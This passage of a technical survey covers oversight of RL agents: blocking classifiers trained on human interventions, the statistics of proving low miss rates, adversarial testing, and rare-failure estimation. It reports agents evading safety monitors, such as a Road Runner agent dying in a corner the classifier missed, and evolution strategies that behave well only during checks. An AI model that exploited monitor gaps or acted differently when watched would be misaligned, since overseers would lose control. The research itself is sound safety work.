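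*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first substantial guarantees of low error when the test cases may come from anywhere, including from an adversary. Before that, none existed even for intervals on a line. Its learner also abstains on some cases, and it examines the unlabelled test cases before it answers, whereas a blocker has to judge each action as it comes. All these results also assume a manageable class of rules that contains the right one. For a neural network that classifies camera images, nobody can check that every network fitting the training data would give the same answer.

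### The miss rate a classifier needs

Without a guarantee for every case, the designer has to settle for a low miss rate. Let $f$ be the chance that the classifier misses a catastrophic action, and let the agent propose $k$ such actions over its lifetime. If each proposal is an independent draw, the chance that none gets through is

$$(1-f)^k.$$

A classifier that catches 99.9 percent of catastrophic actions has only a 37 percent chance of catching all of them over 1,000 attempts. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the fraction it misses, $f$, must be about 5 in 100,000.

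The designer then has to show that the classifier is that reliable. If it misses a fraction $f$ of catastrophic examples, the chance that it catches all $n$ independent ones in a test is $(1-f)^n$. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, note that for small $f$, the chance of seeing no failure in $c/f$ trials is close to $e^{-c}$. With $c = 3$ this is about 5 percent, so a run of about $3/f$ examples without a miss lets the designer reject any miss rate above $f$ with 95 percent confidence. For a miss rate of 5 in 100,000, that is about 60,000 examples.

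| Catastrophic actions attempted | Highest miss rate for a 95% chance that none gets through | Catastrophic test examples needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 195 | 580 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,950 | 5,800 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 19,500 | 58,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 19.5 million | 58 million |

Only catastrophic examples count toward the total, because the classifier cannot miss a catastrophe when the action is safe. If one proposed action in 1,000 is catastrophic, the human must watch 58 million actions to collect 58,000 catastrophic ones. At one per second without a break, that takes almost two years. If the classifier misses even one catastrophic action in the test, the number of catastrophic examples required rises to about 92,000.

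A designer needs fewer examples if they start by assuming that every miss rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After about 19,000 clean examples, they can conclude that the next 1,000 attempts have a 95 percent chance of passing without a miss. This conclusion depends partly on the starting assumption, which an overseer might reasonably reject.

Abel and colleagues do not specify a pass mark, and their fourth step allows repeated attempts, which weakens any test. A classifier whose miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the human trains and tests ten such classifiers, each on fresh examples, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one passes.

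Errors in the human labels also limit how well the classifier can be tested. A human who labels one in 1,000 catastrophic actions as safe errs about 20 times as often as the classifier is allowed to. The data then records those actions as safe, so a classifier that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

### Why the attempts are not independent

Successive video frames are nearly identical, so testing a classifier on 58,000 frames from 100 approaches to a ledge is closer to testing it on 100 independent examples than on 58,000. Errors in use are not independent either, because a classifier with fixed weights that misses a particular state and action will miss it every time.

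Suppose the classifier misses only ledges in deep shadow, which are involved in one in 20,000 of the dangerous proposals in the test data. Its measured miss rate is then exactly what the designer wanted. Later the robot finds a shorter route through a shaded corner, where one in ten dangerous proposals involves such a ledge. The chance that the classifier catches all of even 50 dangerous proposals there is about half a percent.

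The penalty for blocked actions can push the agent toward dangers that the classifier misses. As the agent learns to stop proposing the dangerous actions that the classifier recognises, the unrecognised ones make up a growing share of those it still proposes. Clustering can also help, because an agent that never goes near the shaded corner avoids this weakness, however many other catastrophes it attempts. The formula is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the real risk once the agent starts to learn.

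Errors do cluster in practice. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took templates for school arithmetic problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. On a problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of one small language model's errors came when a particular fraction was 2/7. Two other models had similar weak spots. These problems involve arithmetic rather than physical danger, and Kim and colleagues reported only cases with enough errors to study. Still, a random test could easily contain too few examples of such a weak spot to reveal it.

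They exploited the clustering by learning which inputs tend to cause errors and testing those more often. In the best case, this cut the number of runs needed for a given precision by a factor of 156.

### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

The test-size arithmetic applies to a designer who waits for failures to turn up at random. The researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a model of learning in which somebody looks for failures before the agent acts. A judge can label any record of observations and actions as catastrophic or not, including records of situations that never happened, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. Once it does, it can't consult the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as failure. The learner's performance has two measures, its probability of catastrophe and the reward it collects if none occurs.

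With unlimited computing power, a program could prevent catastrophes by testing the agent in every possible environment before each real run. If the agent did something catastrophic, the program would add that record to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. A competent learner needs only a limited number of such corrections, so the process would end. In practice there are too many environments to test, because their number grows exponentially, as the number of move sequences did in the Atari emulator.

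The practical substitute is an adversary, a second program that earns a reward for inventing situations in which the agent fails. The agent trains on each failure the adversary finds, and starts a real run only after the adversary has tried several times in a row to find another and failed. This form of adversarial training requires an adversary that can find any failure the real world might produce, but the future doesn't have to resemble the past.

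The model also assumes that some policy is safe in every environment. That can't be true if the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, because some environments would produce a disaster whatever the agent did. Christiano's judge is therefore supposed to condemn a record only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. A human judge may fail to condemn a record in which a capable agent does something harmful that looks innocent.

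Searching for dangerous situations saves more samples when the guess about where to look is better. *Online Learning 2*, a post on an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, analyzes this for a learner that chooses among several policies in a safe practice phase. The learner draws test situations from its own guess about where each policy would be dangerous. If the guess always gives the real dangers at least a known fraction of the probability they should have, the number of samples needed depends on that fraction and not on how rare catastrophes are in ordinary use. *Online Learning 2* notes that such a guess may be very hard to find for every policy and situation.

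#### Weaker agents as a guide

Uesato and colleagues trained a network on records from early in the agent's training to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The agent fails often at that stage, and they assumed that it fails in ways related to its later, rarer failures. To find a failure in the finished agent, they generated 1,000 or 10,000 random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one the network rated most likely to lead to failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

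| Simulated task | Failure | Runs to find one at random | Runs with the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a race track | hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Keeping a humanoid body standing | falling over | 110,000 | 33 |

The predictor cut the number of runs needed to find a failure by a median factor, over five agents, of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the humanoid fall even once, random testing would have needed over 300,000 runs, more than the agent used in its entire training.

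They also used importance sampling to estimate how often the agents fail. If the search tries a situation 100 times as often as it would normally occur, each failure there counts as a hundredth of a failure. Estimating the humanoid's true failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 percent confidence, took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000.

A simpler search, which replayed the situations that had caused failures in training, did not help on the driving task. On the humanoid task it usually beat random testing, but once it found no failures. An agent can learn to handle the situations it used to fail in and still fail in others. The predictor may also miss kinds of failure that the weaker agents never showed. Uesato and colleagues drew every starting condition from the training distribution, so their search does not cover a robot that moves somewhere new.

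#### People attacking a classifier

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) treated physical injury in a story as the catastrophe and attacked a classifier trained to detect it. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and the classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. After initially training the classifier on labelled snippets, they attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote snippets that described an injury but got past the classifier. In the second, a language model paraphrased those snippets. In the third, contractors had a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

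The training roughly doubled the average time to find a failure, from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. The remaining failures were mostly milder and more indirect, although the researchers could still construct blatant ones using other tricks.

The attacks made no measurable difference on ordinary snippets. Of 100,033 random test snippets, 2,447 were injurious, and the classifier missed two both before and after the three rounds. Ziegler and colleagues note that measuring such a reliable classifier by random sampling is very expensive, and that comparing two misses with three reveals little.

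Two misses in 2,447 is a miss rate of about 0.08 percent, still about 16 times the rate needed for 1,000 attempts. At the observed rate, the chance of stopping all 1,000 is 44 percent. Because the estimate is based on only two misses, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.26 percent, which would lower the chance to about 8 percent.

Even this required rejecting anything the classifier scored above roughly 0.2 percent for injury, which included about a quarter of harmless snippets. Readers hardly noticed, because the language model could write another continuation. A robot with only one doorway has no alternative, so the same false alarm rate might stop it from working.

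The classifier had 304 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do much better but the problem to stay essentially the same.

### Estimating rates too small to count

Methods from 2025 and 2026 estimate failure rates that are too low to measure by counting failures in a practical number of trials. Most of this work is on language models, whose output varies between runs on the same input.

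Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model before and after safety training to compute how the training changed the probability of each next piece of text. They then reverse this change and amplify the reversal until failures are common enough to count. The probabilities of the text in those failures also show how steeply the failure rate falls between the amplified model and the real one, so one batch of runs is enough for an estimate.

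In the main example, a model writes code to compare two secret passwords. The code should always take the same time to run, because the running time of a plain comparison can leak information about the secret. Two thousand ordinary runs usually show no failures, so they give only an upper limit on the failure rate. With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method can estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

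That is in the range the table requires, with about a sixtieth of the labels. But an error of a factor of three still matters. If the estimate is 5 in 100,000 and the true rate is 15, the chance of getting through 1,000 attempts is 86 percent rather than 95. The method also needs full access to both versions of the model, and it can't be applied directly to a classifier that reads camera images.

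Failure rates are harder to estimate when failures take several forms. A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post about a similar method, gives the example of a model that occasionally calls the user a numbskull or a buffoon. If the exaggerated version says "numbskull" more often but not "buffoon", the estimate misses the second insult and comes out too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that an estimate can collapse even while the search is producing more failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a second model. It samples only from the original and keeps shifting effort toward unfinished outputs that seem likely to end in failure.

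An accurate failure rate for one input may be a poor guide to the rate for another. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and found that innocent rewording of a request can change the rate by orders of magnitude.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with this by giving each input its own probability of failure, $p_i$. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses is then

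$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which, when every $p_i$ is the same, is one minus the earlier formula for the chance that nothing gets through. Usually a few inputs with high probabilities account for much of the risk. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest in a small test, on a suitable scale, and extend it to predict the highest in a much larger set. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

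These forecasts rely on the test inputs and later inputs coming from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small test can miss a rare and dangerous kind of input. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, and the forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested.

They also built a gridworld in which about 0.15 percent of the layouts contain many traps and the rest contain none. A test of 96 layouts usually includes none with traps, while a set of 1,920 includes about three. They retrained the agent so that its worst results would follow the pattern visible in a small test, rather than improving the forecast itself. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and the agent's worst shortfall in reward by a factor of 3.5. The retraining used large sets of layouts in which the traps appeared,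 so it required collecting enough examples of the rare danger first.

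## A classifier trained on human interventions in Atari games

Abel and colleagues had only outlined the procedure in which a person blocks catastrophic actions until a classifier can take over. Saunders and colleagues carried it out in 2017 on three Atari games. In Pong and Space Invaders, their agents learned to play without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, the agent found a way to die that the classifier didn't recognise, and even a corrected classifier let through about one death per 10,000 frames.

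### Four and a half hours of watching

Researchers normally let Atari agents die millions of times, so Saunders and colleagues had to declare some outcomes catastrophic:

| Game | Catastrophe | What happens after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | the paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | the paddle moves up |
| Space Invaders | the player shoots one of their own protective barriers | the player makes the same move without firing |
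| Road Runner | the player loses a life on the first level | the agent chooses again |

They picked only locally avoidable catastrophes, so the overseer needed no skill at the games. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the mistake that loses the point often comes hundreds of frames before the ball goes past the paddle.

Each experiment followed the outline from Abel and colleagues. A new agent played a slowed-down version of the game for 4.5 hours while a researcher watched every frame and blocked catastrophic actions. The researchers then paused the game and trained the classifier, called the Blocker. The classifier took over the blocking, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

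The classifier is a convolutional neural network, which scans an image with small filters that respond to local patterns. Its inputs are a colour image of 105 by 80 pixels and the proposed action. The Pong classifier has two layers of four filters followed by two layers of ten units. The classifiers for the other two games needed four layers of 16 filters and two layers of 20 units. For those games, the researchers also gave the catastrophic examples as much total weight in training as the far more numerous safe ones, and rechecked the labels, especially on frames where the classifier disagreed with the human.

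The researchers chose the threshold by starting very low, where the classifier gave many false alarms, and increasing it until the agent could learn the game. This finds roughly the most cautious setting that still lets the agent learn, but it doesn't measure how often the classifier will miss a catastrophe at that setting.

The blocking rule in Road Runner also had a gap. An agent that has to choose again needs at least one permitted action, so the program never blocked the action with the lowest danger score, even if that score was above the threshold.

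### No catastrophes in two games out of three

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a human and then the classifier oversaw them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate fiftyfold, from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000, but that still amounts to 100 deaths per million frames.

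The Pong classifier also worked on agents it had not been trained with. It blocked every catastrophe attempted by versions of the same agent with different networks and settings, and by an agent that used a different learning algorithm. In the hardest test, the researchers had previously rewarded the agent for entering the forbidden zone. The classifier still blocked every attempt, and the agent went on to master the game.

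A record with no misses is weaker evidence when the agent attempts few catastrophes. Once the original Pong agent had learned the game, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, or about 160 times in a run of 16 million frames. Even with another thousand attempts during learning, a record with no misses would rule out only miss rates above about 0.3 percent. The true rate may well be zero in Pong, where the danger depends on little more than the height of the paddle, but the dangers in Road Runner are more varied.

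### How the agent got past the Road Runner classifier

In Road Runner, a coyote chases the player, who loses a life if caught. On the first level, the player can easily outrun the coyote. But learning agents tend to discover that dying at a precise moment lets them repeat part of that level. They score more points there than on the second level, which takes them a long time to master. The reward therefore encourages the deaths that the classifier has to prevent.

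The first classifier that Saunders and colleagues tried on this agent kept deaths rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the top right corner, where it waited for the coyote to kill it. The classifier presumably missed the danger because this position looks unlike the others in the game.

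Reward made the problem much worse, because the agent received a penalty only when the classifier blocked it. If the classifier missed a death, the agent kept any points that followed from dying. Even if it had found the gap by accident, it then became more likely to repeat the moves that led there. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, meaning inputs that a network gets wrong. Testing the classifier on held-out frames from the first few hours of play could hardly have revealed the problem, since the agent had not yet learned to go to that corner.

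Several earlier spikes in the death rate had been signs of trouble. But the agent's reward fell during those spikes, so training did not reinforce those ways of dying.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the classifier's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. It is not obvious why this helped so much, because correcting the labels added no new frames from the corner. Perhaps the contradictory labels had kept the network from learning a simple rule, such as treating a nearby coyote as dangerous.

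The result gives little reason to be confident that the corrected classifier has no other gaps. An even earlier version also failed when the agent found different positions that the classifier didn't recognise. The classifier behind the 0.0001 figure was therefore at least the third attempt, and agents had exposed the weaknesses of the first two by causing the catastrophes those classifiers were supposed to prevent. The three-page version of the study that Saunders and colleagues published in 2018 covers only Pong and Space Invaders, so its readers see two complete successes.

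### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N.$$

Here $t$ is the average time the person takes to judge one frame, $\rho$ is the number of frames they see for each attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of attempted catastrophes needed to train the classifier. In Pong, $t$ was 0.8 seconds, $\rho$ was 166 and $N$ was 120, so

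$$C = 0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 4.4 hours.

This was quick because the agent had only begun training and kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay out, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had avoided the zone that well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break.

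While 120 examples were enough to train the Pong classifier, many more are needed to show that a classifier is reliable. A designer who wants a 95 percent chance of stopping 1,000 independent attempts needs a test with about 60,000 catastrophic examples and no misses. Putting that number into the formula gives:

| Purpose | Seconds per frame | Frames per attempt | Attempts needed | Watching time |
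|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a beginner | 0.8 | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Train on a careful agent | 0.8 | 100,000 | 120 | 111 days |
| Test on beginners | 0.8 | 166 | 60,000 | 92 days |
| Test on a careful agent | 0.8 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 152 years |

At 2,000 working hours a year, those 152 years of continuous watching would take one person more than 650 years. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person needs at least about a tenth of a second to judge each frame. Even at that speed, the job would take 19 years of continuous watching.

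The estimate of 92 days for beginners is also optimistic, because it assumes that the agent stays a beginner. At one attempt every 166 frames, 60,000 attempts take about 10 million frames. A Pong agent learns to make fewer attempts after about 200,000 frames, so the overseer would have to start again with a new agent at least 50 times.

Avoiding one danger can keep an agent from ever encountering another, so the overseer gets no examples of the second. In Space Invaders, the agent starts at the left of the screen. After the human blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and for many episodes never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples for all three barriers would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or at the right. This is easy in a game, but with a real robot it may mean deliberately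 placing the robot next to something dangerous.

The catastrophes in all three games also occur at the beginning. If the overseer had to wait for the agent to reach Road Runner's second level, the labour would increase by orders of magnitude. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores rooms and jumps between ledges, the algorithms of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. At 0.8 seconds per frame, the overseer would need two and a half years to watch them all. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their method as implemented would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to anything more complex.

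The classifier saved a good deal of labour in the games where it worked. According to the 2018 version of the study, Saunders and colleagues labelled about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in four hours, whereas supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. At the same rate of 10,000 frames an hour, it would have taken 500 hours. The difference may arise because the agent chose an action only once every four frames.

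### Why agents return to known dangers

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the classifier could be removed once an agent had learned to avoid the blocked actions. After the usual period of human oversight, nobody blocked the agents, but they still received a penalty for every catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in a whole game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm treated every reward or penalty as +1 or −1, which makes the comparison weaker. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents that never had oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any game.

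There were two plausible explanations. The Pong agent's network gives each action a probability, and the agent then picks one at random, so it might simply have been unlucky now and then. Alternatively, further training might have made the network forget that the action was bad. To find out which, the researchers took agents protected by the classifier and counted how often they attempted a catastrophe, with and without the random choice and with learning on or off:

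| How the agent picks its action | Attempts per game, still learning | Attempts per game, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | 0.079 | 0 |

While the agent was still learning, removing the random choice made the attempts more frequent. Turning off learning reduced them with or without the random choice. This is strong evidence for forgetting. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the network's probability of a catastrophic action kept drifting between about one in a billion and 0.3.

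Turning off learning isn't a complete solution, though. If a designer froze the network while that probability was 0.3, the agent would keep proposing the action. A frozen agent also can't get better at its task.

#### How a network forgets

An agent with a table of values does not have this problem, because its other moves never change the entry that a fall has lowered.

A network uses the same weights for every state, so it can forget what it learned about states it no longer trains on. Many agents store their recent experience and train on random samples from it. If an agent stores its last million frames and now meets a particular danger once in 100,000 frames, the store contains about ten examples, and a training batch of 32 frames includes one only once in roughly 3,000 updates. The other updates adjust the weights for ordinary play and may raise the value of the dangerous action as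 a side effect. If the agent avoids the danger completely, the last example eventually drops out of the store, and nothing corrects the network until the agent tries the action again.

*Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a very simple game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right and can step left or right. Reward increases with height, but there is a fatal drop beyond the right-hand edge. The solution is to climb when low and step back when close to the edge. A DQN agent, which uses a network to estimate the values in Q-learning, learned this policy quickly. With continued training, however, it alternated between this policy and one that always moved right, and it kept falling at a rate that settled to a constant.

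Their remedy, which they call intrinsic fear, is a second network that estimates the probability $d(s)$ that a catastrophe will follow within a few moves of state $s$. It trains on two stored lists. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the last few states before it go on the danger list, and the earlier ones go on the safe list. Half of each training batch comes from each list, so the second network keeps seeing old catastrophes however rare they become. If $y$ is the value toward which Q-learning would normally adjust its estimate, the agent uses

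$$y - \lambda\, d(s')$$

instead, where $s'$ is the next state and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. The agent can then learn to turn back before reaching the edge, without another fall to remind it.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 games. In Cart-Pole, where the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart, an ordinary DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times. Some agents with intrinsic fear failed only a few hundred times over millions of steps, but others did much worse. Their second network gave a warning only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues therefore extended the danger list to the last 20 states before each catastrophe. Early in training, however, whole games lasted fewer than 20 moves, so every state counted as dangerous. To address this, they increased $\lambda$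 gradually over a million steps.

The results were less reassuring in Seaquest, a submarine game where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear raised the agent's score but left its rate of catastrophes about the same. The agent seemed to have fewer catastrophes at first, then to accept more of them in exchange for more points. A penalty allows this trade, which a working block would prevent.

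A later version of the study, *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016), added two more games. The agents scored higher in both, and in Asteroids they also lost fewer lives. The paper also bounds how much intrinsic fear can reduce the agent's reward. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the estimates of danger are accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in danger states, then the agent loses at most $\lambda\epsilon$ of average reward per step. In the Atari games $\lambda$ was 0.5, so if the best policy spends 1 percent of its time in danger states, the agent loses at most 0.005 per step. In Adventure Seeker $\lambda$ was 40, so the bound is meaningless once $\epsilon$ reaches 2.5 percent, because the agent could then lose the entire reward.

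Human blocking can prevent the first catastrophe, which intrinsic fear can't do because its danger list is empty until one has happened. The classifier that Saunders and colleagues trained also avoids forgetting, because its weights stay fixed after the human leaves. But this means it can't learn about new dangers, such as the corner in Road Runner. The researchers suggest bringing the human back for further rounds of labelling as the agent's behaviour changes. If the classifier is retrained this way, it may start to forget unless the old catastrophic examples stay in the training data.

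### Ensembles, look-ahead and learned simulators

Saunders and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce the human labour. One was to use agents that seek out catastrophes early, so that the overseer sees more of them per hour. Another was to let the overseer take breaks while the agent is far from danger, but the program that decides when to call the overseer back must never miss a new danger, so the reliability problem remains. They also warned that agents that learn faster can increase the labour, because they soon stop producing examples of catastrophes.

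Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, combined human labels with a learned world model. They trained four classifiers on the labels, and trained several networks to predict what will happen next. Before each move, the system simulates the agent's next few steps in each predictive network and averages the classifiers' danger estimates at each step. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, a planner replaces the move with a safer one.

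Looking several steps ahead allows the system to handle catastrophes that are not locally avoidable, meaning that changing only the last action would be too late. In one test, a puck had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area, and could need up to 13 steps to stop from full speed. A classifier that judged only the next move failed because by the time it intervened, the puck could no longer stop. Looking ten steps ahead prevented almost all catastrophes. In another version of the task, where the puck could stop at once, the one-step classifier also did well.

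Look-ahead also makes labelling easier, because the human marks only the forbidden area and doesn't have to work out how early the puck should brake. Labelling took about 0.1 seconds per frame, compared with 0.8 in Pong, and about three hours in total for the simpler tasks and five for a simulated four-legged walker. Xu and colleagues kept catastrophes frequent during this phase by hiding the penalties from the agent, so that it didn't learn to avoid the obstacle, and by starting some runs next to the obstacle. Both measures keep $\rho$ low, but they would be hard to justify where a single catastrophe does real harm. The thresholds were also high, at 0.96 or 0.99, so the system could allow a move even when it predicted a 90 percent chance of catastrophe.

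Xu and colleagues stored dangerous and safe experience separately and trained the agent on equal amounts of each. They credit this with reducing forgetting, whereas Lipton and colleagues found that training more often on catastrophes did not help. Xu and colleagues' evidence is hard to interpret because the agents they compared also differed in whether a classifier blocked their actions.

A learned simulator can avoid some of the danger of collecting labels. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, trained one on recordings of people behaving safely in a three-dimensional object-collecting game. Human contractors then gave feedback on behaviour inside the simulator. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning. With this method, nobody has to wait for a real agent to attempt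 something dangerous, but the simulator must represent unsafe behaviour accurately despite being trained on safe behaviour.

### What people's interventions actually record

Later work has mostly studied people helping a robot succeed at a task, which is broader than preventing catastrophes. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm over about 200,000 steps. People tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress. The robot's current action was on average about equally good whether or not the person intervened, so a catastrophe classifier given only the current state and action would struggle to predict these interventions. It might also learn to block a robot for being slow. People's corrections were often poor too, and the robot's final policy usually had a better action available.

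Someone who intervenes only to prevent catastrophes gives cleaner labels, but they contain little information about the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyses agents rewarded only for avoiding interventions. Only one policy avoids all interventions if the human objects to every action except the best one, but a huge number do if the human objects to just one bad action in one state, and most of these may be useless. In one experiment, the human stopped a simulated lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground, and the agent learned never to land. The Atari agents did not have this problem because they were also rewarded for the game's score.

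Another way to save labour is to get more training data from each intervention. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) showed drivers in a simulator where the car was heading over the next second. If the driver took over, the agent was also trained on the next few predicted states, on the assumption that the same correction would be right there too. The agent reached a 76 percent success rate after 10,000 steps, of which people had controlled 2,900. The best of the older methods needed at least 3,200 human-controlled steps and did not exceed 46 percent. The method worked best when it extended each correction over about four predicted steps, because the same correction was less likely to apply over longer stretches.

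Two systems from 2026 automate most interventions on real robot arms. In *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a network estimates how close the robot is to success. When progress stalls for several steps, a second policy steers the robot toward a more promising state that it reached after a similar past failure. This reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3 percent to 14.6 percent. But the system is designed to detect when a robot is stuck, and accidents can also happen while a robot is making good progress.

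In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the system learns during training when to help, when to hand back control, and which of two kinds of automatic help to use. People controlled 0.77 percent of the steps, compared with 54.03 percent under a standard method in which a person makes all the corrections. Automatic help was still active more than half the time. The remaining human takeovers came mostly early in training, when the inexperienced policy could enter unsafe states. Somebody therefore still had to watch for danger during runs of about half an hour to two hours, and the labour formula includes watching time, however rarely the person steps in.

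## What blocking does to the agent's learning

Abel and colleagues expected blocking to have only minimal side effects on learning. But even when the overseer blocks the right actions, the effect depends on what the agent observes after a block and how its algorithm uses that observation. The agent may learn to avoid the blocked action, to keep proposing it, or to avoid the overseer.

### What the robot observes after a block

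Suppose the robot on the loading platform is beside the ledge and about to step south. The overseer can keep it in place and penalize it, as in the lava gridworld. They can substitute a safe action, as Saunders and colleagues did in Pong, where the paddle moved up after a block. Or they can remove "south" from the available actions before the robot chooses, which researchers call action masking.

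With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 100 and north as the safe substitute, a Q-learning robot ends up with these values for stepping south:

| Method | What the robot observes | Value it learns for "south" |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, robot stays put | same square, −100 | −92.7 |
| Substitute, recorded as "south" | the square to the north, 0 | 6.6 |
| Substitute, recorded as "north" | the square to the north, 0 | none (stays at its starting value) |
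| Masking | only the results of permitted moves | none (stays at its starting value) |

The penalty makes the step an ordinary bad move, so the robot stops proposing it. If the overseer substitutes north for south without a penalty, the robot learns that choosing "south" moves it north. If the overseer instead substituted west, which is the best move, "south" would look as good as "west", and the robot would have no reason to stop proposing it. The robot would then fall as soon as nobody was there to block it.

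Masking can also distort the agent's value estimates if updates include blocked actions. Q-learning updates each estimate using the highest value in the next state, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) specifies that a masked agent must take this maximum over permitted actions only. Suppose every move gave a reward of -1 and the exit added nothing. All the true values would be negative, but the unused entry for "south" would stay at zero. If the update included that entry, moving to any square beside the ledge would look as good as leaving the platform.

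### Agents whose actions somebody else may change

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such interventions. Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process has one extra component,

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that action $a$ takes effect in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without an overseer, this is just $\pi(a \mid s)$. Masking sets it to zero for forbidden actions and scales up the others to compensate. Because $P_A$ depends on the whole policy, the model also covers an overseer who checks how the agent would behave somewhere else before letting it act here.

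Several definitions of the best policy agree in an ordinary Markov decision process but differ once somebody changes the agent's actions, so algorithms that normally reach the same policy may then reach different ones. In the versions that Langlois and Everitt analyse, the agent sees which action took effect.

**Q-learning** updates the entry for the action that took effect, and it estimates the next state's value from the best action there, whether or not the overseer would allow that action. This calculation does not depend on $P_A$. If every state-action pair keeps occurring, the estimates converge on the optimal values for an environment with no overseer.

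**Sarsa** values the next state by the next action instead of the best one, and its two variants differ in which next action they use. "Virtual Sarsa" draws it from the agent's own policy, so its estimates, like Q-learning's, don't account for the overseer. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action that actually took effect, so its estimates include future interventions. The agent still picks its current action as if nobody would change it. It therefore heads for states where the overseer interferes less, but doesn't try to get its current action past the overseer.

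**Evolution strategies** test many complete policies and favour those that collect the most reward, regardless of why they do well. They can therefore find any behaviour that gets around the overseer, including behaving well only during checks.

Earlier work attributed such differences to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or a different one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns about its own policy but still ignores the overseer.

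#### A supervisor who checks a simulation

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment to show the differences. The agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10 percent of the time. It can then complete the task properly, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort:

| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
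| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

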